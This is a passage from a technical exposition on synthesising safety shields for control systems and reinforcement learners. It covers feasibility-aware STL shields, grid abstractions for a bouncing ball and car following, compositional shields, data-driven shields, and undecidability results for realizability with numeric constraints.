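1. List the conditions in the STL rules. The engine rules have eight: four compare the time with τ, T, η and ς/2, two identify the mode, and two are |μ| < 0.2 and |μ| < 0.02.
2. Replace each condition with a true-or-false signal and solve the ordinary safety game. The opponent chooses the inputs and the system's possibly faulty outputs, and the shield chooses the corrected outputs.
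3. Build a *relaxation automaton*, which marks what the shield can never receive. This includes contradictory conditions and impossible sequences. For example, "the time is at least τ" cannot become false after it has been true. Engineers can add further facts about the system.
4. Build a *feasibility automaton*, which marks the combinations that the shield must never put out because no real numbers satisfy them.
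5. Combine both automata with the winning region from step 2 and solve the game again.

The shield now wins automatically if the opponent chooses the same contradiction, "not below 0.2, yet below 0.02", since this can't happen in reality, but it loses if it chooses the contradiction itself. When μ is 0.3 after the switch to normal mode, the shield's only remaining option is to make both B1 and B2 true. This changes two signals instead of one, but some numbers satisfy both.

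The tool finds the contradictions by testing combinations of conditions with a solver. Eight conditions have 256 combinations, but the three groups of conditions, on time, mode and μ, share no variables, so they can be tested separately in 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 tests. When a combination is impossible, the solver also identifies a smallest set of conditions that already contradict each other, and the tool can discard every other combination containing that set without testing it. The tool also checks only the combinations that matter for the winning strategy.

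### From true and false back to a number

While the system is running, the shield converts the numbers into true-or-false signals and looks up its answer. If the answer leaves those signals unchanged, the original numbers pass through. Otherwise the shield needs a new number. The condition "|μ| below 0.2" permits infinitely many, and a solver may return any of them, including 0 or −0.19. A signal that jumps between such values may satisfy the rule and still disrupt the components that use it.

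Wu and colleagues therefore look for a value close to the recent past. The shield first extrapolates the signal by regression, a standard method of fitting a trend to data, and checks whether the predicted value satisfies the conditions. If it does not, a linear programming solver looks for the permitted value closest to the average of the last N values:

minimise |μ_i − (μ_{i−1} + … + μ_{i−N})/N|.

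Suppose the last three values in power mode were 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, and the system then outputs 0.5. A straight line through the three values predicts 0.20, which is barely too high. The solver returns the average of the three values, 0.16.

The objective only ranks the permitted values, so it cannot prevent every jump. If the engine leaves power mode after the same three values and the tighter limit applies at once, the solver's best choice is a value just under 0.02. Wu and colleagues call the objective a robustness criterion, but it can favor values with lower STL robustness. A value just under 0.02 has almost no margin, whereas μ = 0 would have the largest possible margin but cause a bigger jump.

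### Synthesis times, response times and simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 13 sets of rules from seven applications. In ten of the sets, the feasibility automaton excluded at least one contradiction, so impossible outputs are not unique to the engine. They do not report how often an ordinary shield would have chosen an impossible output. The table lists the largest set of rules for each application.

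| Application | Rules | Shield states | Synthesis (s) | No correction (µs) | Correction by prediction (µs) | Correction by solver (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 5 | 158 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 245 | 280 |
| Car at an intersection | 2 | 164 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 318 | 202 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 292 | 290 |
| Drones | 2 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 299 | 314 |
| General control | 3 | 118 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 299 | 395 |
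| Blood glucose | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 225 | 313 |
| Water tank | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 295 | 222 |

Synthesis took at most a little over a second on an ordinary desktop processor. This doesn't include the time to translate the STL rules into an automaton, because the tool takes the automaton as its input. A step without a correction took less than a microsecond, and a correction took less than half a millisecond.

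The prediction was meant to save time, but it was slower than the solver in four of the 13 cases and only moderately faster in most of the others. This may be partly because the tool uses the same solver to check the predictions. Prediction may still be worth using to keep the signal smooth.

In a simulation of the engine, a shield for all five rules kept μ within its limits as the engine moved between startup, normal and power mode. A second simulation used the intersection from Raman and colleagues' work, where a car must stop to let another cross. The car approached at 2 m/s and was supposed to stop after five seconds, but Wu and colleagues injected a fault at six seconds that made it accelerate. The shield prevented a collision by keeping the car stopped until the other had passed, and its corrections came from prediction alone.

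The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The plots show corrected signals without wild jumps, but Wu and colleagues don't measure smoothness or systematically compare their solver with one that lacks the objective.

### Missing physics and mixed conditions

When the shield replaces an error reading μ of 0.3 with 0.02, the mixture in the cylinder does not change, and the engine keeps running with too much or too little fuel. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the shield does not correct the flawed system and only keeps its output from harming other components that use the signal. A shield that reduces a throttle command, by contrast, directly affects the car.

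The shield also has no model of how the system moves. It can therefore work with any controller, but the engineer has to put the physics into the rules. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the 93-litre limit from a model of the tank, whereas in the version that Wu and colleagues use, the rule already contains that number. At the intersection, the rule requires a speed below 0.1 m/s when the other car is near, but the synthesis does not check whether the brakes can slow the car to that speed in time.

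Some rules do not fit the method. The linear programming solver needs linear conditions, so it could not handle the squares in the friction circle. A hard limit on how much a signal may change per step would require comparing the new value with the last one. The solver could apply such a limit while the system is running, but the game would have to include it too, because otherwise there might be no permitted value left. Wu and colleagues leave to future work rules that require something to happen eventually and rules that compare several runs of a system.

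The throttle rule, u ≤ 1 − 20κ, exposes another weakness because it relates an output to an input, while most conditions in the benchmarks concern only one or the other. Wu and colleagues consider such cases rare and use an SMT solver to check whether every input has an output that satisfies the combination. If some input has none, the shield must avoid the combination.

This test can be too strict. Suppose the throttle must also be at least 0.3 in bends where κ is at most 0.03. A shield could use 0.3 in those bends and 0 in sharper ones. But "u ≤ 1 − 20κ and u ≥ 0.3" has no solution at κ = 0.04, so this combination fails the test and the shield may not use it in any bend, including the gentle ones that require it. The algorithm would then wrongly report that no shield exists. To avoid this, a translation has to distinguish the curvatures at which a combination is possible from those at which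 it is not.

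## Dividing space into cells: a bouncing ball and a following car

The simplest way to treat gentle and sharp bends differently is to divide curvature into bands, as in the earlier approximation of the throttle rule. Engineers can divide speeds, distances and heights in the same way. The result is a *grid abstraction*, which divides a continuous space into finitely many boxes, or *cells*, and uses each cell as one letter or one state in the classical construction. The one-litre bands of the hot-water tank were a one-dimensional grid.

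### The throttle rule on a grid

Curvature from 0 to 0.05 can be divided into ten cells 0.005 wide, and throttle from 0 to 1 into ten cells 0.1 wide. Pairing them gives an alphabet of 100 letters. Each cell includes its upper edge, and every reading falls into exactly one cell, which rules out the impossible combinations that several thresholds on one quantity can produce.

As with the earlier bands, the sharpest bend in each cell sets the limit. Between 0.020 and 0.025, the shield can therefore allow at most 0.5, even near the lower edge, where almost 0.6 is safe.

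A simple bound covers any limit that varies with curvature. Let h be the width of the curvature cells, d the width of the throttle cells, and L the steepest slope of the limit. Within one curvature cell, the limit changes by at most L × h. Rounding it down to the edge of a throttle cell costs less than d. Hence

lost throttle ≤ L × h + d.

For the throttle rule, this gives 20 × 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.2. The actual loss stays below 0.1 because the limits at the ends of the curvature cells happen to fall on edges of throttle cells, so rounding adds no loss.

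A single slope for the whole range can be much too pessimistic. On the friction circle at 12.5 m/s, the share of grip left for accelerating falls by 0.005 across the first curvature cell but by 0.35 across the last. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which uses a grid to build shields from data, suggests estimating such slopes locally to make the result less conservative.

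The number of cells grows quickly with the number of quantities. If the throttle limit also depended on speed and road friction, with ten cells for each of the four quantities, the alphabet would have 10,000 letters. Halving every cell's width in each quantity halves the bound on the lost throttle but multiplies the number of letters by 4 for two quantities and by 16 for four.

The construction fails in the sharpest curvature cell, from 0.045 to 0.050. The throttle limit at 0.050 is 0, and even the lowest throttle cell contains values above 0, so the shield must block all ten throttle cells. The algorithm would report that no shield exists, although zero throttle satisfies the rule in every bend. A finer grid has the same problem, because its last curvature cell still reaches 0.050 and its lowest throttle cell still contains positive values. Giving zero throttle its own cell solves the problem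 and adds ten letters.

With that change, the grid can also handle the minimum throttle of 0.3 in bends where κ is at most 0.03, which Wu and colleagues' feasibility test could not. The shield sets the throttle between 0.3 and 0.4 in cells with gentle bends and to 0 in cells with sharper ones.

Finer cells help when the rule allows a range of values. Suppose the throttle must stay within 0.05 of its limit, so that the car does not drive too slowly. Across a curvature cell 0.005 wide, the permitted band moves by 0.1, twice its own width, so no single throttle value is permitted throughout the cell. Across a cell 0.001 wide, the band moves by only 0.02. This leaves a range of throttle values 0.03 wide that is permitted throughout the cell, and throttle cells 0.01 wide fit inside it.

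### A ball that must keep bouncing

The throttle rule has no memory, so it needs cells only as letters. When the system moves, cells must also serve as states, and the algorithm needs the possible transitions between them. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) built shields of this sort in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*.

The running example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit it. A hit drives the ball downwards, but works only when the ball is at least 4 m above the ground. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. The ball counts as dead once it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less, and the shield must ensure this never happens. The player also tries to hit as rarely as possible. A learner without a shield, given a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball, needed about 48 hits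 in two minutes, and its strategy was still unsafe.

The ball's state is its height and velocity, so the cells are squares in a two-dimensional grid. A side of 0.02 (in metres and metres per second) gives 900,000 cells, and a side of 0.01 gives 3.6 million. For each cell and action, the algorithm records every cell that the ball can reach by the next decision, starting from anywhere in the first cell. The backward computation for safety games then runs on the cells, starting from those that contain a dead state. At run time, the shield looks up the ball's current cell and allows the actions that can lead only to winning cells.

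Brorholt and colleagues prove that such a shield is safe for the real ball if no arrow is missing. But a safe strategy may exist for the ball even when none exists for the grid. One state in a cell is enough to justify an arrow, so a chain of arrows may enter a cell at one corner and leave from another, along a path that no real ball could follow.

### Computing where a cell leads

For the ball, we can express whether one cell can lead to another as a formula about real numbers. An algorithm can decide this formula, but it may need doubly exponential time. If the motion involves sines or cosines, the problem is undecidable in general. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compared two approximations.

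*Rigorous reachability* computes a set that contains every state the ball could reach, plus a small margin. The program used here, JuliaReach, computes this set in many small time steps. The margin may add arrows between cells that should not exist, but no real arrow is ever missing, so any shield this method produces is safe by construction. The extra arrows can make the shield too strict or leave no shield.

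Sampling is much cruder. The algorithm places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which gives n² points for the ball. It simulates each point until the next decision and draws an arrow to every cell where a simulation ends. For random effects, it either samples the random values in the same way or assumes the worst one, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. Every arrow matches a transition that can happen, but the algorithm may miss some transitions, and then the proof no longer applies. Brorholt and colleagues compare this to the "barbaric method", a name they credit to Oded Maler.

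They tested the sampled shields with a player that acts at random, since a trained player might rarely try anything dangerous. Each shield had to prevent safety violations in all of a million runs.

| Method | Side of a cell | Setting | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
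| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

With a cell size of 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists. At 0.01, it succeeded only with the smaller time step, so the time step may need refining as well as the cells. The ball is also a favourable case for rigorous reachability, because its motion between bounces is linear.

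The sampled shields did well partly because a few samples are enough to predict the ball's next cell reliably. With three points per dimension and cells no larger than 1, an arrow led to the cell the ball actually reached in more than 99 per cent of 100 million random steps. A missing arrow also does no harm if the same action has another arrow to a lost cell, because the shield forbids that action anyway.

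The number of samples can determine whether a shield is found. For another system, a circuit that raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts, sampling two points per dimension on the coarsest grid gave a shield, but sampling three or four gave none. The two-point shield existed only because the sampling had missed some arrows. It still passed its test without an unsafe run, though nobody has proved it safe. On finer grids every setting produced a shield, so the missed arrows may have belonged to paths that the real circuit cannot take.

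*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) also gets a guarantee, from very few simulations. It simulates only the centre of each cell, but requires the path to keep a certain distance from every limit. If the path does, paths from anywhere else in the cell also stay within the limits. The required distance acts like the first term in the throttle bound, and the system loses that much room for manoeuvre.

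### Following another car

In a second experiment by Brorholt and colleagues, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Each car can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down, and both can reverse. If the car in front is close or is reversing fast, a stationary follower has to reverse. Other researchers had designed a safe strategy for this task by hand, whereas the sampling method needed only the model.

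The grid covers both cars' speeds and the distance between them. With a side length of 1, there are 190,000 cells, and the algorithm classified even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the side length gives eight times as many cells, about 1.5 million. With these smaller cells, the algorithm found a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points. No test run was unsafe, so the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

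A coarse grid can make a constant gap appear to shrink. If both cars travel at exactly 5.5 m/s and decide once a second, the gap never changes. But the coarse grid records only that both speeds lie between 5 and 6 m/s, so the follower could be almost 1 m/s faster and the gap could shrink by almost a metre. That may be enough to move it into the next cell, where the same thing can happen again, so on the grid the gap can close by a metre every second. Cells half as wide reduce this imaginary closing speed to half a metre per second. A shield exists on the grid only if the follower can stay safe despite the imaginary motion as well as the real motion.

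The learner performed worse when the shield was added only after training. With the shield picking at random among the safe actions, the learner's cost was 11,371 (lower is better), with 13.5 interventions on average. When the shield chose replacements to minimise cost, the cost fell to 10,768, but the interventions rose to 17.4. A learner that trained with the shield in place achieved a cost of 6,912. It had learned to drive well within the limits, instead of relying on a strategy that the shield kept overruling.

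Learners without a shield generally had the lowest costs when the penalty for unsafe behaviour was small. Larger penalties made them safer but never guaranteed safety.

### Choosing better coordinates

When a grid fails, a finer one is not always the best fix. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point circling a disc-shaped obstacle centred on the origin. There is nothing to control, and the point is safe whenever its circle is larger than the disc.

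If a grid of squares with a side of 1 covers the plane and the disc has a radius of 0.5, the disc touches the four central squares, so these are unsafe. Between two observations, the point moves about 69 degrees clockwise around the origin. From (1, 0), just outside the central squares, it moves to about (0.36, −0.93), inside one of them. The point is still at distance 1 from the origin and will never touch the disc, but the square it started in now has an arrow to an unsafe one. The same happens to the other squares, until the algorithm has marked them all unsafe.

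The problem disappears in polar coordinates, where each cell covers a range of angles and a range of distances from the origin. The distance never changes, so no arrow leads from a safe cell to an unsafe one, and even a coarse grid works.

For the bouncing ball, the corresponding quantity is mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Per kilogram, it equals 9.81p + v²/2, where p is height and v is velocity. Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy and kept velocity as the other coordinate. When they kept height instead of velocity, the algorithm marked every cell unsafe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

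| System | Cells before | Time before | Cells after | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 19 min | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 0.51 s | 400 | 0.24 s |

The satellite example extends the circling point with actions for moving inwards and outwards, and with several small obstacles. The satellite earns a reward for reaching destinations. A learner scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid and 1.50 with the shield from polar coordinates. The shield from the original grid blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle, so much of the drop in score probably came from the grid rather than the safety rule.

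For the pole on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable constant quantity. They ran the backward computation for only three steps on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, which gave a rough outline of the safe region. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of it and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to the curve. A grid of 20 by 20 cells was enough for a shield in the new coordinates, but in the original ones the full computation on a grid that size marked everything unsafe. They do not yet have a general method for finding such coordinates.

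Even a large grid can produce a small shield, because neighbouring cells often allow the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes the shield and then merges such cells into larger boxes without changing what the shield allows. For the ball, it took 218 seconds to compute a shield with 1.43 million cells and another 53 seconds to reduce it to 2,972 boxes. A learner trained with this shield needed about 35 hits in two minutes, and none of its 10,000 test runs was unsafe. With energy as a coordinate, the tool took 5 seconds and produced 79 boxes.

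Automation adds two weak points. The tool draws random effects from their distribution instead of testing them systematically, so it can miss rare outcomes. For systems with a lot of randomness, Brorholt and colleagues ran 20 simulations from each sample point. The user also has to decide whether states outside the grid count as safe. The ball's grid ends at a height of 11 m and a speed of 13 m/s, and a fast ball can leave it. If the states outside count as safe, the shield allows more actions, but the tool has not checked what the ball does there. If they count as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

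### Several cars in a row

A shield for two cars needs a grid with three dimensions, two for the cars' speeds and one for the distance between them. A joint grid for a line of ten cars would need 19 dimensions, for ten speeds and nine distances. If speeds between −10 and 20 m/s come in steps of 2 m/s and distances up to 200 m in steps of 1 m, two cars have 51,200 joint states and three cars have 164 million.

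In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) build a separate shield for each car. Every car except the leader chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 m. If two cars collide, both stop and no longer respond to control.

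A separate shield for a car in the middle of the line cannot exist without further assumptions. The car behind might run into it, and once it is stuck it cannot keep a proper distance from the car in front. The solution starts at the back of the line:

1. The rearmost car has nobody behind it. Its shield can guarantee that it never hits the car in front.
2. The shield for the next car assumes this guarantee, and in return guarantees a safe gap to the car ahead of it.
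3. Each further car relies in the same way on the guarantees of the cars behind it.

The argument is not circular, because no guarantee depends on itself. The cars do not need to communicate while driving, because under the assumptions, responsibility for each gap is assigned to a car in advance.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. After they reduced the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 m, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield served all nine followers in a line of ten cars.

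Each run was scored by the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Cars that chose at random among the safe actions scored 71,871, an average gap of about 80 m if each car records one distance a second. Training the cars one after another with their shields in place reduced the score to 26,435, or about 29 m. An established learning method without shields scored 16,854 in its best training run, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Its other training runs often scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe behaviour.

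The method requires someone to find suitable guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". In a second example, a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, a tank is certain to meet demand only if the tanks that feed it never run empty. With this guarantee in place for every tank, computing the shields took less than a second. A joint shield might allow more actions than separate ones, since the cars could coordinate risky moves. The proofs also cover only finite state spaces, and Brorholt and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

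### Shields for unknown dynamics

A proof about a finite model protects the real system only if the model is shown to correspond to that system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) leaves this to a separate step with its own error bound. In its example of an aircraft lining up with a runway, the theorems apply to a model with only 16 states: five sideways positions times three headings, plus one for failure.

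Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, include the connection in the proof, even though they start without equations for the system. They have only recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The method works as follows:

1. For each action, fit a model that predicts the next state and gives a bound ε on its error, which holds with a chosen probability. The model combines a neural network with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty.
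2. Use the model to predict where all the states in a cell would go, allowing for random disturbances.
3. Calculate a lowest and a highest probability of landing in each other cell. For the lowest, shrink the target cell by ε and count only disturbances for which the whole prediction fits inside. For the highest, enlarge the target by ε and count every disturbance for which the prediction touches it. Both figures also allow for the chance that the error exceeds ε.
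4. Assume the worst probabilities within these ranges, and repeatedly remove actions that could make the probability of a violation reach 5 per cent.

*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) makes a similar distinction without the probabilities. It derives a smaller and a larger set of reachable states from learned bounds, then lists the cells that lie entirely within the smaller set and those that at least touch the larger one.

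Reed and Lahijanian's guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, disturbances must have a maximum size, since unbounded ones would eventually push a system out of any bounded region. Second, the unknown motion must be smooth, and someone has to supply a limit on how strongly it can vary. A finite set of recordings cannot confirm that limit, because the system might behave differently between the recorded points.

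For a two-dimensional system, the method used 1,000 recorded steps per action. Building the grid model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. Reed and Lahijanian then ran a million simulations of 1,000 steps each from random states and found no violations.

Their larger example is an Earth-observing satellite that turns using reaction wheels. It must not run out of power or spin the wheels too fast. The satellite has 35 possible actions, and the recordings contain 125,000 steps for each. The grid has six dimensions and 51,450 states, or about six cells per dimension on average, compared with almost a thousand for the ball at a cell size of 0.02. Building the model took 17 hours. The shield could guarantee safety for the next two one-minute steps in 59.6 per cent of the states. In 20.4 per cent, no action came with that guarantee.

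The shield guaranteed safety for only two steps, but in simulation all 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random under it survived for ten orbits. All those without it failed well before then. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. They suspect this is because the state variables include how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction. Smaller cells cannot supply that information. Adding direction as a variable could, but it would also add dimensions to a grid that already takes 17 hours to build.

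## Limits on the change of throttle, acceleration and jerk

Closing the throttle abruptly in a bend can cost a car its grip, just as opening it too far can. An engineer may therefore want to combine two of the earlier rules, the limit set by curvature and the limit of 0.1 on how much the throttle may change per step:

- G (u ≤ 1 − 20κ)
- G (|u⁺ − u| ≤ 0.1)

Here u⁺ is the throttle at the next step. The limit on changes compares two values of the same signal at different times. As the count of histories showed, no finite set of states can monitor this limit exactly, so the shield has to store the last throttle value it sent to the engine, which is a real number.

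### When the two throttle rules conflict

The curvature rule and the limit on throttle changes can together leave the shield without a legal move, although zero throttle always satisfies the first and any constant throttle satisfies the second. Suppose the throttle is 0.9 on a straight and the next curvature reading is 0.03. The curvature rule now allows at most 0.4, but the limit on changes only lets the throttle fall to 0.8. The shield should have intervened earlier, and how much earlier depends on how quickly the curvature can change.

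If the curvature can jump to any value from 0 to 0.05 between two steps, the sharpest bend may always come next. The throttle must be 0 in that bend, and the shield can bring it to 0 in one step only from 0.1 or less, so the backward computation removes every throttle above 0.1. The shield can reach 0 from all the remaining values, so the computation ends after one round. As a result, the car never gets more than a tenth of full throttle, even on a long straight.

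Suppose the curvature changes by at most 0.005 per step. The throttle limit then falls by at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 per step, which is also the most the throttle can fall in one step. If the throttle is within the limit now, lowering it by 0.1, or to 0 if it is below 0.1, keeps it within the next limit. The shield can therefore enforce the original curvature rule without an extra safety margin.

With changes in curvature of up to 0.01 per step, the limit can fall twice as fast as the throttle. On a straight, the next limit may be 0.8, so a throttle above 0.9 is too high to come down in time. The limit after that may be 0.6, which rules out anything above 0.8. Looking three more steps ahead lowers the highest safe throttle on the straight to 0.7, 0.6 and finally 0.5. It falls no further because the curvature cannot exceed 0.05.

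| κ (1/m) | Highest safe throttle if κ can jump anywhere | If κ changes by at most 0.01 per step | If κ changes by at most 0.005 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assumption about the road lets the shield allow up to 0.9 more throttle, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. If the car is at full throttle and the curvature jumps from 0 to 0.02, the shield needs four steps to bring the throttle down to the new limit of 0.6, and it violates the curvature rule in the first three. Someone has to check the assumption against a map or the standards the road was built to.

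The assumption also means that storing the last throttle value is no longer enough. The shield must store the last curvature as well, because the next curvature depends on the current one.

### Encoding a computer in a specification

The backward computation ended quickly for the throttle because both quantities are bounded and the rules are simple. But no algorithm can give the right answer for every specification that compares values across steps, because such specifications can describe any computer program.

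The proof uses a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, a and b, which hold whole numbers and start at 0. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, or test whether a counter is 0 and subtract 1 if it is not. Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

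We can turn any such machine into a safety specification. At every step, the system outputs a, b and the number ℓ of the current instruction. Suppose instruction 1 is "add 1 to a and go to 2", and instruction 2 is "if b is 0, go to 5; otherwise subtract 1 from b and go to 3". The specification then contains the rules:

- G (ℓ = 1 → a⁺ = a + 1 ∧ b⁺ = b ∧ ℓ⁺ = 2)
- G (ℓ = 2 ∧ b = 0 → a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ = b ∧ ℓ⁺ = 5)
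- G (ℓ = 2 ∧ b > 0 → a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ = b − 1 ∧ ℓ⁺ = 3)

The other instructions get similar rules. Two more rules require the system to start with ℓ = 1 and both counters at 0, and never to reach the halting instruction. Each output determines the next, so the system can satisfy the rules forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that decided realizability for all specifications of this kind would therefore also decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do. The argument works for real numbers as well as integers, because the counters start at 0 and change only by 1.

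This encoding relies on addition, but realizability is still undecidable without it. *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL* (Bhaskar and Praveen, 2022) proves this for formulas that can compare integers a few steps apart using only "less than" and "equal to". Such formulas can require a number to grow but not to grow by exactly 1, so in the proof the two players check each other.

In the game, the environment chooses an integer x at each step, and then the system chooses an integer y. The difference x − y represents one counter at even steps and the other at odd steps. The system normally keeps y constant, while the environment picks the instructions and changes x. For "add 1", the formula requires only that x be larger than it was two steps earlier. If the environment adds more than 1, the system can prove this by choosing a y strictly between the old and new x.

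Suppose y is 5 and x is 8, so the counter is at 3. If the environment raises x to 10, the system plays y = 9 and wins. If the environment correctly raises x to 9, no integer lies between 8 and 9, so the system has to leave y at 5. If neither player cheats, the system wins if and only if the machine returns to its halting state infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. This winning condition is not a pure safety property, unlike the one in the encoding with addition. The trick also fails for real numbers, since there is always another real number between any two different ones.

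In another of their examples, whether the system can win depends on the kind of number used. The system must lower y at every step and prevent the environment's x from ever lying strictly between the previous two values of y. Over the integers, the system wins by playing 0, −1, −2 and so on, because no integer lies between consecutive values. Over the natural numbers it loses, because y cannot keep falling forever. It also loses over the real numbers, because the environment can always choose an x between the two values.

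A class of specifications can be undecidable even though some of its members are very easy to solve. For example, the rule G (y⁺ > x) requires y to always exceed the previous x. The system can satisfy it by remembering x and setting the next y to x + 1. The two throttle rules are almost as easy to solve.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

One option is to forbid comparisons between different steps. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (2023) proves that realizability is then decidable, provided an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". The proof rewrites the specification as ordinary LTL, as the designers of the lidar robot in the next section do.

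Comparisons across steps can make such a rewriting impossible. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) proves that some formulas with next values produce patterns of true and false that no ordinary formula can describe. Formulas without next values never produce such patterns. The earlier rule that a valve must never have closed more often than it has opened gives one of these patterns. A formula with next values can describe it by using a number that rises by 1 at each opening, falls by 1 at each closing and never becomes negative.

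Bhaskar and Praveen found a less drastic restriction for integers with order. Realizability is decidable if the formula compares only the system's values across steps and refers to the environment's values only within a single step. Their example is a cloud service that must allocate more resources whenever the number of virtual machines rises. This rule breaks the restriction because it compares the number of machines, which the environment sets, with its previous value. The specification meets the restriction if the environment instead signals only whether a new request has arrived. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as for ordinary LTL.

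*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) studies the easier question of *satisfiability*, whether at least one finite run satisfies a formula. Its algorithm explores possible runs step by step and summarises each history in a formula about the current values. It abandons a run if the run reaches the same obligations again and the new summary allows no values that the earlier one did not.

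For example, suppose x starts below 0 and y starts at 1. At every step y must rise and x must not, until the two are equal. After one step, we know only that x is below 0 and y is above 1. After two steps, we know only the same thing, so the algorithm stops and correctly reports that no run satisfies the formula. Without checking for this repetition, it would keep extending the run forever.

Geatti and colleagues say that a formula has *finite memory* if only finitely many different summaries can occur, and prove that the algorithm always stops for such formulas. No algorithm can recognise finite memory in general, but they identify five classes that have it:

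- formulas that never compare values from different steps;
- formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "next";
- formulas with *bounded lookback*, in which chains of comparisons that link values from step to step cannot exceed a fixed length, apart from links that are equalities;
- formulas over rational numbers in which every condition that may have to hold repeatedly compares a variable with another variable or a constant;
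- formulas over integers in which every such condition is an equality between variables, a comparison with a constant or a condition on remainders.

The limit on throttle changes appears to belong to none of these classes, because it links each throttle value to the next throughout the run and contains the constant 0.1 as well as the two variables. Yet it can have finite memory. If the throttle starts at 0, it can be at most 0.1 after one step, 0.2 after two and 1 after ten, and from then on the summary stays the same. The five classes are useful because they are easy to describe, but algorithms can also solve some problems outside them.

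Checking satisfiability is also of limited use for a shield, because it only shows whether the rules can be met when the environment cooperates. For example, the curvature rule and the earlier minimum throttle of 0.3 are satisfiable together because both can be met on a straight road, but the pair is unrealizable.

### Automata that store values

A *register automaton* is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers. Each register can store a value that the automaton has read, and a transition can depend on how the current value compares with the stored ones. According to *A Generic Solution to Register-bounded Synthesis with an Application to Discrete Orders* (2022), the original register automata could test only whether two values are equal. If the automaton can also test which of two values is larger, one register is enough to check that the throttle never rises. Checking a limit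 of 0.1 on the change in throttle also requires addition, which neither kind of automaton supports.

Storing values makes synthesis much harder. Researchers often write specifications as *universal* register automata, which accept a sequence only if every possible run accepts it. Different runs can check different requirements, so a specification with many requirements stays short. But synthesis from universal register automata is undecidable even if they can test only whether values are equal.

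*Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains* (2020) describes two ways earlier work avoided this problem. Some researchers required the specification to be deterministic, so that each input sequence leads to only one run. Others fixed in advance the number of registers the synthesised system may use. *A Generic Solution to Register-bounded Synthesis* proves that fixing this number also works for natural numbers with order. The algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the number of registers in the specification and the system.

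A negative answer from such an algorithm does not prove that the specification is unrealizable. If no system with two registers satisfies the specification, one with three still might.

### Solvers that may never finish

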